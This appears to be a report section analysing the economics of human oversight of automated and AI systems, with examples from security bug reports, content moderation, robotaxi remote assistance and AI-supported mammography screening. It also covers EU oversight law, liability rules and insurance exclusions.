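Security research has the clearest bottleneck, because AI finds flaws faster than people can deal with them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in other people's software. In a critical review reported by Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, a fix rate of about 4%. The true rate is likely higher, because some of the reports were probably too recent for a fix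 and a maintainer may repair a flaw before the ledger records it.

A maintainer has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, write a repair and make sure it breaks nothing else. If that takes two hours at the professional rate, each report costs $146 to handle, and the 4,866 open reports would cost about $710,000. Many maintainers of free software are volunteers, so they do this work without pay, in response to a search they did not choose to run. In the refund example, by contrast, the retailer pays for the check and outsiders get much of the benefit.

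AI can also write repairs. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, some in projects as large as 4.5 million lines of code. That was a year before the count of Anthropic's ledger, and such agents have surely improved since. Even if repairs cost less to write, maintainers would still have to decide whether to accept each one, because accepting a change to security code without reading it is itself a risk.

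### Content moderation

Social media platforms have used automated monitors for years, and people handle the cases that software can't settle. In October 2024, as it cut hundreds of jobs in Malaysia, TikTok told Reuters that automated technology removed 80% of the content that broke its rules. In August 2025, when TikTok planned to cut hundreds of moderation jobs in London, the BBC reported that the figure was 85%. TikTok was also moving some of the London work to other European offices and outside contractors, so it was replacing expensive reviewers with cheaper ones as well as with software.

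These percentages cover only removed content. If TikTok's software and moderators both missed a video, it appears in neither figure. A platform that stopped looking for the hard cases would also report a higher automated share.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each language, along with indicators of how accurate their automated systems are. The breakdown by language can reveal cuts that a total would hide. In May 2024 the European Commission noted that X had reduced its moderation team by almost 20% since its October 2023 report. Over the same period, the number of EU languages the team covered fell from eleven to seven, leaving four languages with no human moderation.

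The accuracy figures are harder to use. When a platform calculates its error rate from successful appeals, it leaves out harmful posts that stayed up and wrong removals that nobody appealed. A platform could therefore lower this rate by making appeals more tedious, without moderating more accurately.

Meta has given a rare estimate of mistaken removals that doesn't depend on appeals alone. Joel Kaplan, its policy chief, wrote in January 2025 that Meta had been removing millions of items a day and that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. If a moderator costs $12.50 an hour, the contract rate in Nairobi, and takes 30 seconds per item, each check costs about 10 cents, and reviewing a million removals costs about $104,000. If the moderator also catches 70% of the wrong removals, the check pays for itself when a wrong removal costs the platform more than roughly $0.75 to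 $1.50. A small business that loses its page may lose thousands of dollars, but the platform loses only some advertising, and its loss may be below that threshold unless users leave in large numbers.

Meta chose to remove less content rather than check more of it. It kept automated enforcement for the most serious violations and relied on user reports for the rest. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half from the previous quarter. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to a surge of such posts in March and partly to its work on reducing mistakes, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the policy. They are still consistent with a higher threshold for enforcement, which leads to fewer false alarms but more missed violations.

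### Robotaxis and the people who assist them

Early self-driving cars carried a safety driver who watched the road and could take over at any moment. This full human review required one full-time person per car. Robotaxi companies have since removed the driver from much of their service and kept remote assistants. When a car's software can't resolve a situation, such as a blocked road, it alerts an assistant, who looks through the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a path. In this report's terms, the companies replaced full review with a cascade in which the software selects which cases to escalate.

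Published ratios of staff to cars should be compared with care because they count different groups of workers. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise, then owned by General Motors, employed 1.5 operations workers for every vehicle. Cruise told CNBC that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Both figures can be true because the first covers a much wider range of staff. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, reported far fewer remote assistants per car than Cruise. It told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

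The cost of assistance per ride is

w × h / N,

where w is an assistant's hourly cost, h is the number of car-hours per ride, including time spent parked, charging or driving empty, and N is the number of cars per assistant. Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week in early 2026, so 3,000 cars work out at 1.26 car-hours per ride. The table uses the American office rate of $36 an hour. Waymo's real cost is probably lower, because some of its assistants work in the Philippines.

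| Cars per person on duty | Cost per ride |
|---|---|
| 1 | $45.36 |
| 15 | $3.02 |
| 20 | $2.27 |
| 43 | $1.06 |
| 100 | $0.45 |

With one assistant per car, the service could hardly compete with an ordinary taxi. Almost all of the saving comes from the first few increases in the number of cars per assistant. Moving from one assistant per 20 cars to one per 43 saves $1.21 a ride, while moving from there to one per 100 would save only another 61 cents. A company at Waymo's ratio therefore has little reason to use fewer assistants per car, especially if that leaves passengers waiting in stationary cars.

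The number of cars per remote assistant depends partly on the cars' ability and not only on the company's efforts to save money, because a company can't raise it much unless its cars need less help. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. With 15 to 20 cars each, assistants would have been busy for between 30% and 80% of their shift. In Bartolucci and Vivo's queue model, the waiting factor is 0.4 at 30% and 4 at 80%. Longer waits matter because a robotaxi waiting for an answer may be blocking a street. At one assistant per 43 cars, the average car can't need help more than about 2.3% of the time, even if the assistants never rest.

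Remote assistance does little about errors that the car doesn't detect. A car that confidently misjudges a pedestrian's path won't request help, and a remote assistant would have no time to respond. Safety drivers were meant to catch that kind of error. Whether it was right to remove them depends on how often the cars crash, which outsiders can check because American regulators require companies to report crashes of self-driving vehicles. These reports are better evidence than revert or appeal rates, though they don't show how many crashes an attentive safety driver would have prevented.

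### Which checks lasted

The people who remain in each field mostly handle cases the machine can't finish alone. A stranded robotaxi earns nothing until someone helps it, and at Google DeepMind a person still has to steer or edit most changes before they are ready. Human review shrank for finished work that would have gone ahead anyway, such as a code change that passes its tests or a post that software has already judged. This fits the distinction between a human step and a human check. A firm notices a missing step at once because the work stops, but if a check is missing, the work still goes out, and faster than before.

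How easily a company can undo an error also seems to matter. An engineer can revert a bad change in minutes and a platform can restore a post, so both can justify thinner review by expecting to correct errors later. Robotaxi companies can't do the same for collisions, which are irreversible. But even a reversible error has to be found before anyone can correct it, and in software and moderation the same cuts that let more errors through also leave fewer people to find them.

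Robotaxi crashes are public, and the operator bears much of the loss. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. By contrast, no platform has lost its right to operate over one wrongly removed post, and software customers often can't tell which unreviewed code change caused a failure.

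Robotaxi companies did not bring back the safety driver after these losses. They could instead make the cars safer and show it with crash records over millions of miles. A software company or a platform could similarly have independent reviewers recheck a random sample of the work that no person now sees. But it would have to pay for the rechecks itself, and the main thing it could learn is that it had cut human review too far.

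## Cost–benefit studies of keeping or removing a human check

A cost–benefit study of a human check compares the check with its alternatives, counting what each one costs and the losses it prevents. The most complete examples come from breast-cancer screening, where many programmes pay two radiologists to read every scan and AI can now do some of the reading. Governments and firms have also estimated the cost of overseeing AI, but they have mostly left out the losses that oversight prevents.

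### How a study is built

Researchers were studying whether a second reader of mammograms is worth paying for before today's AI existed. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* (Posso, Carles and colleagues, 2016) used data from 28,636 women in Spain to compare two readers for everyone with cheaper arrangements, including one that kept the second reader only for a woman's first screening. Newer studies also compare options that use AI in place of one reader, as a third reader or as the only reader.

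The choice of whose costs to count matters as much. Screening studies usually count the health service's costs, including staff, AI fees, follow-up tests and treatment, but not a patient's lost wages. They do count the patient's health, whereas the refund retailer's accounts leave out a customer's missed rent payment.

A study also needs a way to value a missed cancer. Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011), in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, compared two readers with one reader helped by older detection software, and measured the cost per cancer detected. That measure doesn't show how much a health service should be willing to pay for each detection. Later studies mostly use the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, which is one year in full health. A year at 80% of full health counts as 0.8. Researchers then calculate each option's net monetary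 benefit,

V × Q − C,

where Q is the number of QALYs, C is the cost and V is the most the health service will pay for a QALY, usually £20,000 in British studies. An option that gains 0.001 QALYs per woman and costs £10 more is worth choosing, because the health gain is worth £20. This is the break-even rule with the loss from an error measured in health and treatment costs.

Most inputs are uncertain, so researchers vary them one at a time, or all at once in thousands of simulated runs, to see whether the best option changes. For screening, the important inputs are the cost of a reading, the fee for the AI, the accuracy of each option and the benefit of finding a cancer early.

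### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on accuracy comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

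| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that AI support cut radiologists' readings by 44% and raised cancer detection by 29%, with almost no change in false alarms. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had found a smaller rise in detection that just missed statistical significance.

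The latest results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These are often aggressive, and some are cancers that the readers missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. A press release, carried by ecancer as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), presents this as a 12% reduction, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers set out to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, and narrowly succeeded.

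Gommers and colleagues also found that AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. This comparison needs care because the researchers counted 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although the groups were almost the same size and should have had about the same number. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Many of the remaining 65 were probably cancers that the next screening would have found. Chance may explain some, and others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to treatment without benefit.

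At least one radiologist read every scan in the trial, and Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing radiologists with AI. The trial used one AI system, one type of scanner and fairly experienced readers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method.

### What a reading costs

AI support in MASAI saved 0.92 readings per woman. Whether that saving covers the cost of the AI depends on the cost of a reading, which varies widely across four economic evaluations.

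*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a radiologist costs €79 an hour and reads 29 scans an hour, or €2.70 per scan. For Britain, *Cost-effectiveness requirements for implementing artificial intelligence technology* (Vargas-Palacios, Sharma and Sagoo, 2023) uses £5.90, while *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) uses £25.11. The figures in *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Goh, Lim and colleagues, 2026) imply a fee of 17.50 Singapore dollars. The table applies MASAI's saving in readings to each set of prices.

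| Setting | One human reading | AI, per scan | Net saving per scan | Fall in reading cost that would erase the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | €2.70 | €1.90 | €0.58 | 24% |
| Britain, 2023 study | £5.90 | £4.72 | £0.71 | 13% |
| Britain, 2026 study | £25.11 | £5.91 | £17.19 | 74% |
| Singapore | S$17.50 | S$5.00 | S$11.10 | 69% |

The two British studies describe the same job in the same health service, but one puts its price at more than four times the other's. Hill and Roadevin put the average radiologist's salary at £113,962. Over about 1,650 working hours a year, their price of £25.11 would buy about 22 minutes of a radiologist's time, while the Swedish readers take two minutes. Hill and Roadevin's adjustments for temporary staff, workload and disagreements between readers explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

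At the lower prices, small changes in pay or fees determine whether the AI is worth buying. Vargas-Palacios and colleagues found that it was worth buying at up to £5.50 per scan, only 78 pence above its expected price. Temporary radiologists cost £10.30 per reading, and having them cover another tenth of the service would raise the £5.50 limit by about 14%. A free licence would cut Hill and Roadevin's £5.91 by only about a third, because the rest pays for computer systems, governance and the staff who introduce and oversee the software.

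In a scenario where an outside company reads the scans for €4.80 each, Lyth and colleagues report that AI support raises lifetime screening costs by €31,752 per 1,000 women. This is surprising, because AI support uses fewer readers and so should save more when readers are more expensive. The figure fits a comparison between AI support with outsourced readers and standard screening with in-house readers. If both used outsourced readers, AI support would cut screening costs by about €15,000 per 1,000 women.

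Pay may also understate what a radiologist's time is worth. Hill and Roadevin cite a 29% shortage of consultant radiologists in Britain. When a hospital can't hire more of them, time spent on screening reduces the time available for patients who already have symptoms. Lyth and colleagues similarly argue that the shortage could justify a slightly higher cost even if AI found no extra cancers.

### What an earlier diagnosis is worth

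Lyth and colleagues found that, at €2.70 per reading, AI support saved €20,703 on readers per 1,000 women and cost €20,840, so the two nearly cancelled out. The overall saving of €59,320 came from treating cancers at an earlier stage. The modelled health gain was 10.8 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), worth €540,000 at the study's benchmark of €50,000 per QALY.

MASAI's final results have since undermined an assumption behind these gains. Lyth and colleagues took detection rates from the interim analysis and assumed that every extra cancer found at screening would otherwise have appeared between screenings. That assumption roughly halves the number of interval cancers, but the trial later found a fall of only 12%. If the benefits shrank in proportion, AI support would save about €14,000 and gain fewer than three QALYs per 1,000 women. This may be too pessimistic, because a woman also benefits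 when screening finds her cancer two years earlier than the next round would have.

In Hill and Roadevin's British model, replacing one of the two readers with AI adds only 0.00019 QALYs per woman, or less than two hours of full health, compared with nearly four days in the Swedish model. Some of the difference arises because Swedish women start screening at 40 rather than 50 and go every two years instead of every three. But the models also differ in how much health each early detection gains. In the British model, screening finds 219 more cancers per 100,000 women and gains 19 QALYs, or about one month of full health per cancer. In the Swedish model, screening finds about 18 cancers per 1,000 women that would otherwise have been found between screenings, with a gain of about seven months each.

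Because of this and the difference in reading costs, a human reader has to meet very different standards in the two models. Leaving aside savings on treatment, a €2.70 reading in the Swedish model pays for itself if it finds one extra cancer in about 11,000 scans, while a £25.11 reading in the British model has to find one in about 70. AI-supported screening in MASAI found one cancer per 156 women in total, so by the British figures no human reader could justify the cost through better health alone. That standard seems too strict, and the British model may undervalue early detection.

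Both models also discount future health, which makes a check look less valuable when its benefits come late. At the British rate of 3.5% a year, a year of health gained 25 years from now counts 42% as much as one gained today, while the programme pays its readers now.

### Whether to keep the last reader

Hill and Roadevin compared four ways to read a scan. The table compares each alternative with the current practice of using two radiologists, per woman invited, with health valued at £20,000 per QALY.

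| Who reads the scan | Change in cost | Value of the health gain | Breast-cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | – | – | 1,545 |
| One radiologist and AI | −£31.07 | £3.80 | 1,506 |
| Two radiologists and AI | +£72.79 | £4.60 | 1,491 |
| AI alone | −£159.55 | £1.80 | 1,535 |

AI alone has the highest net benefit, and Hill and Roadevin give it a 100% probability of being the most cost-effective option. They are much less certain that it improves health, with estimates ranging from a loss worth about £15 per woman to a gain worth about £19. AI alone remains the best option across that range because the saving on staff is much larger. They also tested doubling the AI's price, but this makes little difference because a human reading costs more than four times the original price. Cutting the cost of a reading to the £5.90 used in the earlier British study would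 have been a harder test, because the saving per scan from removing both readers would fall from £44.31 to £5.89.

Keeping one radiologist alongside the AI prevents 29 deaths per 100,000 women and costs £128 more per woman, or about £443,000 per death prevented. At £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), preventing a death would have to add 22 years in full health to justify that cost. If the extra cost is entirely readers' time and a reading costs £5.90, the cost per death prevented falls to about £104,000, which five years in full health would justify. A health service could reasonably keep the last reader at this lower price even if it would reasonably remove them at the higher one.

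The Swedish model supports keeping the readers. Lyth and colleagues tested an arrangement in which AI alone handles low-risk scans and one radiologist reads the rest. Per 1,000 women, it saved about €30,000 on screening compared with their main AI option but lost 5.6 QALYs, worth €280,000. Even if the true health loss were only a quarter of that, it would outweigh the savings.

False alarms can also make it more expensive to remove the human. In Goh and colleagues' model for Singapore, AI alone costs S$80 per scan, compared with S$97.50 for AI with a radiologist and S$110 for two radiologists. But AI alone is the most expensive option overall because it raises 4,097 false alarms per 10,000 women over repeated screenings, compared with 1,225 when a radiologist also reads the scans. It misses fewer cancers, 85 instead of 131. By these figures, a health service that drops the radiologist pays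 about S$30,000 for each QALY it gains. Goh and colleagues call AI with a radiologist the most cost-effective option, but at their own threshold of S$50,000 per QALY, AI alone should be the better choice.

Vargas-Palacios and colleagues likewise found that false alarms mattered more than missed cancers. When they increased the share of healthy women the AI correctly cleared, by about two percentage points, the highest worthwhile price rose to £8.85 per scan. Finding more cancers hardly changed the result. An AI that was a few points worse than the readers on both measures was not worth using even if it was free.

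### The European Commission's estimate

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that this oversight would cost the organisation using a system €5,000 to €8,000 a year (more exactly, €7,764), or about a tenth of a full-time job.

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) supplied the cost estimates in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. They valued staff time at €32 an hour, the average for the information and communication sector. At that wage, €7,764 buys 243 hours a year, or about one hour per working day. Most experts at the study's workshop thought the wage was too low for people who work on AI. The study priced an outside assessor's review of a system's documents at €400 an hour, more than twelve times the rate for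 the deployer's own staff.

The number of hours is a bigger problem than the wage, because the estimate uses the same number however many decisions the system makes. Suppose a public agency's AI decides 1,600 benefit claims a day, as many cases as the refund agent handles. At that volume, 243 hours a year allows 1.5 seconds per claim. If a monitor flagged 5% of claims and a person spent three minutes on each, review would take 1,460 hours a year and cost about €47,000, six times the estimate. An hour a day is realistic for a system that makes a few dozen decisions a day, or for someone who only watches overall performance.

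The estimate may be too high for some deployers. The method assumes that firms start with no oversight, so a firm that already checks its system would pay less. The Commission also said that the cost would depend on how the system is used and might not arise.

The Commission's total estimate of €100 million to €500 million for complying with the Act leaves out human oversight, because it covers only the companies that supply AI and not those that use it. A supplier would pay roughly €6,000 to €7,000 per system. Oversight would cost the user about as much every year, or €25,000 to €40,000 over five years. The Commission did not estimate how many errors this oversight would catch, so its figures can't show whether the money is well spent.

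### A bank's agent

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) puts human oversight at 70–75% of the variable costs of an AI customer-service agent in banking, and tokens at 20–25%. It is the source of the claim, often repeated by consultants, that people account for most of the cost of running an AI agent. The shares exclude fixed costs such as computer infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent. McKinsey attributes the figures to its own experience and gives no sample or method. It also sells advice on managing AI, so it has an interest in persuading firms that the costs are complicated.

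The figures are at least plausible. McKinsey expects risk experts and other specialists to review 10–20% of runs when an AI agent signs up new bank customers. In one example, raising the number of new customers from 2,500 to 5,000 a year adds about $5,000 to the cost, or $2 per additional customer. If oversight makes up 70–75% of that $2, it costs between $7 and $15 per reviewed case, which pays for about six to twelve minutes of a reviewer's time at the American professional rate.

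On these shares, a 90% fall in token prices would cut variable costs by only about a fifth. Halving the number of runs that people review would save more than free tokens would. McKinsey therefore advises firms to redesign the work so that fewer cases need review. This is sound if the agent makes fewer mistakes or the signal used to choose cases for review improves. But a firm can get the same saving by raising the threshold for review and letting more errors through, and cost records alone would look the same in either case.

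Part of the token bill pays for checking. According to McKinsey Quarterly's *Is that AI agent worth it?*, about 60% of the cost of an agent's task goes on refining answers, which includes checking, repairing and rechecking them. If that held for the bank's agent, checking by people and machines together would make up about 85% of its variable costs. McKinsey Quarterly also reports that a fifth of the organisations in a survey had limited their use of AI because of its running costs.

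Oversight still looks affordable compared with the work the agents replace. McKinsey estimates that agents can cut the full cost of opening a bank account from $50–$150 to $10–$30, even with two to four teams of people overseeing them. A bank that kept all of this oversight would therefore still get most of the possible saving.

### Losses outside the calculation

None of these estimates includes a rare failure that affects many cases at once. A faulty update to a single AI system could affect a whole national programme, whereas two radiologists make separate mistakes. Hill and Roadevin acknowledge that they did not model updates, but they mention only the possibility that updates improve accuracy, which would strengthen their result.

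Suppose a fault made an AI working alone miss half of all cancers for three months. Britain's programme reads 1.95 million scans a year, so at MASAI's detection rate about 1,560 women would be diagnosed late. If each lost ten months of healthy life, the harm would offset the £26 million that Hill and Roadevin expect AI alone to save in a year. One such fault per decade would leave most of the saving intact. But without human readers to compare the AI with, a fault might go unnoticed for much longer than three months. Keeping radiologists to read a random sample of scans could limit that risk.

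McKinsey's accounts also leave out harm to people outside the firm. It recommends measuring the value of completed work against its full cost, and neither figure includes the harm to a customer whom the bank wrongly turns away. The screening studies account for such harm better because a public health service counts its patients' health as a benefit.

The studies also assume that reviewers stay as attentive as they were at the start. MASAI is better evidence on this than most experiments because its radiologists were doing their ordinary work, with fewer than seven cancers per 1,000 women. Its results therefore already include any prevalence effect on readers at that rate. The AI group would also have had to find 22% fewer cancers to fall to the level of standard screening.

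But the trial enrolled women for only 20 months, while the Swedish model applies the trial's detection rates to 34 years of screening. Over that time, radiologists may come to rely on the AI's marks. The mammogram experiment described earlier showed that wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced readers. Sorting by risk also leaves very few cancers among the scans that only one person reads, where a lapse in attention would be hardest to notice.

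A British trial called EDITH will test AI on nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to Hill and Roadevin. The trial could measure the single reader's attention directly by adding old scans with known cancers to the low-risk queue and recording how many the reader finds in the first year and in the third.

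## Legal duties, liability and insurance

At a 1% error rate, careful review of refunds is worth its cost to society but not to the retailer, because customers would have borne most of the loss it prevents. The law can keep the review in place by requiring it or by making the retailer pay for the losses it would have prevented. Legal requirements usually specify that a person must be involved, rather than what the review must achieve. Liability can reward review that prevents losses, but only if victims make claims and deployers can pay them.

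### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be enabled to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26(2) also requires deployers to choose overseers with competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*.

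The duties in Article 14 concern what overseers are able to do. The word "effectively" might support a stricter reading, but the article sets no detection rate, minimum time per case or test of the overseers. A deployer with trained staff, a clear display and a stop button could probably comply even if its reviewers missed most errors.

The Act has a more specific rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each reviewer independently catches 54% of false matches, the rate in the web-agent experiment, together they catch 79%. The gain is smaller if both tend to miss the same false matches, such as those between people who look alike. National or EU law can waive the second reviewer as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false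 match can seriously harm the person identified.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed those for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the amendment are late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

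Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but suppliers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private firm could therefore deploy a system in 2027 and avoid Article 14 as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The amendment also relaxed a general duty on staff training, so firms must now support the development of their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

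Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A deployer may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

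Adding a person who approves everything does not avoid Article 22, because regulators' guidance rules out a "token gesture". The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains that the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data. This is closer to a standard for the quality of review than anything in Article 14, but it is hard to enforce. A regulator can confirm a reviewer's authority from a job description but cannot tell from an approval whether the reviewer weighed the data.

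Article 22 may change. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objects that a European Commission proposal would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, dropped that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks start only once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing article therefore still applies.

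Neither law is likely to protect the retailer's customers. Retail refunds are not on the AI Act's high-risk list, and a refused $150 refund would rarely count as a significant effect under the GDPR.

### Green's objection

Washington State's facial recognition law requires public agencies to subject decisions with legal effects to "meaningful human review", defined as review by trained people who have the authority to alter the decision. The definition specifies who must review a decision but not how carefully, so a trained official who approves every match without looking would seem to satisfy it.

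Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks policies that require human oversight of algorithms can do harm. His survey of 41 such policies, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), identified two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them. The second, which follows from the first, is that the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them, because the promise of human review gives agencies a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the operator who should have caught it. Green has since added that overseers often have many cases and little time (Hindi, 2025, *Green*).

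The first claim is too strong if it covers every kind of review, since people catch most simple errors. But in Beck and colleagues' study, participants caught only 31% of the figures that violated a definition, and many government decisions consist of applying definitions.

The argument about legitimacy holds even if reviewers catch some errors. Suppose an agency would reject a system that gets 5% of decisions wrong, but accepts it because it believes reviewers will catch 90% of the errors, leaving only 0.5% of decisions wrong. If reviewers actually catch 31%, 3.5% of decisions stay wrong, about seven times what the agency thought it was accepting. The harm comes from relying on a detection rate that nobody has measured, because without the promise of review the agency would have rejected the system and avoided all of these errors.

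### Making the deployer pay

If a deployer has to pay for all the harm its errors cause, its interest matches society's. Shavell (2005), an economic analysis of accident law, shows that people who can pay for all the harm they might cause will take the best level of care and will engage in a risky activity only if its benefits exceed the expected harm.

The table applies this to the refund agent at a 1% error rate. Each error costs the retailer $150 and the customer $300. The retailer can skip review, pay for a five-second click that catches 13.6% of errors, or pay for a three-minute review that catches 70%. Each figure in the table is the retailer's expected cost per refund, including any review and the errors that get through.

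| Legal rule | No review | Click | Careful review | Cheapest for the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer bears only its own loss | $1.50 | $1.35 | $2.25 | Click |
| A person must approve every refund | Not allowed | $1.35 | $2.25 | Click |
| Retailer pays for all harm | $4.50 | $3.94 | $3.15 | Careful review |
| Retailer pays for customers' losses unless a person approved the refund | $4.50 | $1.35 | $2.25 | Click |
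| Retailer pays for customers' losses unless the review was careful | $4.50 | $3.94 | $2.25 | Careful review |

Requiring a person's approval would not change the retailer's behaviour in this case, because it already prefers to have someone click to approve without careful review. Holding the retailer fully liable makes careful review its cheapest option, and nobody has to specify how it should check.

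The last two rows are negligence rules, under which an injurer pays only if it took less than due care. They differ in what a court accepts as due care. If a court accepts any human approval, the retailer can avoid an expected $3.00 of liability per refund with a five-cent click that prevents only 61 cents of loss. How well a negligence rule works therefore depends on how well courts can distinguish a real review from an empty one.

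### Claims that never come and firms that can't pay

With these figures, full liability leads the retailer to prefer careful review to the click only if it expects to pay at least $160 of each $300 loss, or about 53%. Many customers would never claim. They may not know that the refusal was a mistake, may be unable to prove that it caused the missed rent payment, or may find $300 too little to sue over. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, uses the term "disappearing defendant" for the problem of injurers who never come to court. If one wronged customer in ten claimed successfully, a court would have to award each of them about 5.3 times the loss to make careful review worthwhile for the retailer, and ten times the loss to make it bear the full cost.

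Liability can also fail even when everyone knows who caused the harm. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one, because they can't lose more than they have. One wrong refund won't bankrupt a retailer, but a faulty update that affects thousands of decisions might bankrupt a small firm.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that such a fault causes $5 million of harm, and that a check costing $20,000 a year cuts the chance to 0.2%. The check prevents an average of $40,000 of harm a year, so it is worth its cost to society. But a firm with $500,000 in assets can't lose more than that. If it is liable whenever it causes harm, the check saves it only $4,000 a year, so it won't buy it. Under this rule, a firm needs at least $2.5 million in assets before the check is worth buying. Under negligence it needs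 only $2 million, because taking due care removes its liability completely rather than just making an accident less likely. Shavell proves that negligence has this advantage more generally, though very poor firms will neglect their duty under either rule.

Shavell's remedies include requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets and extending liability to others who have assets and can control the risk. For an AI agent, liability could extend to its developer. Another remedy is to regulate safety directly, which works even when the firm is poor. But a firm that follows the regulations doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may still do too much of the risky activity. If the law required only careful review, customers would still lose an average of 90 cents per refund from errors that reviewers miss.

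### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance can make up for a firm's lack of assets, but its effect on checking depends on whether the insurer can observe how carefully the firm checks. At a 1% error rate, full cover for customers' losses should cost about $3.00 per refund without review, $2.59 with the click and $0.90 with careful review. If the insurer can observe the level of review, it will set premiums to match, and the retailer will choose careful review. If it charges the same premium for every level of review, the retailer will go back to using the click. Shavell (2004) concludes for the same reason in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't.

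Shavell (1986) notes that insurers can verify a safety device more easily than they can verify behaviour. This probably favours automated monitors over human reviewers. An insurer can confirm that a monitor runs on every refund and test it on known errors, but a timesheet doesn't show whether a reviewer was paying attention.

Insurers have so far done more to exclude AI losses than to price human checks on AI. Ordinary policies used to cover AI risks implicitly. The law firm Fenwick describes a move towards explicit terms, which sometimes grant cover but more often exclude it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the analytics company Verisk that writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The main one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI from a business's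 general liability policy, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have since gone from "discussing to implementing" exclusions.

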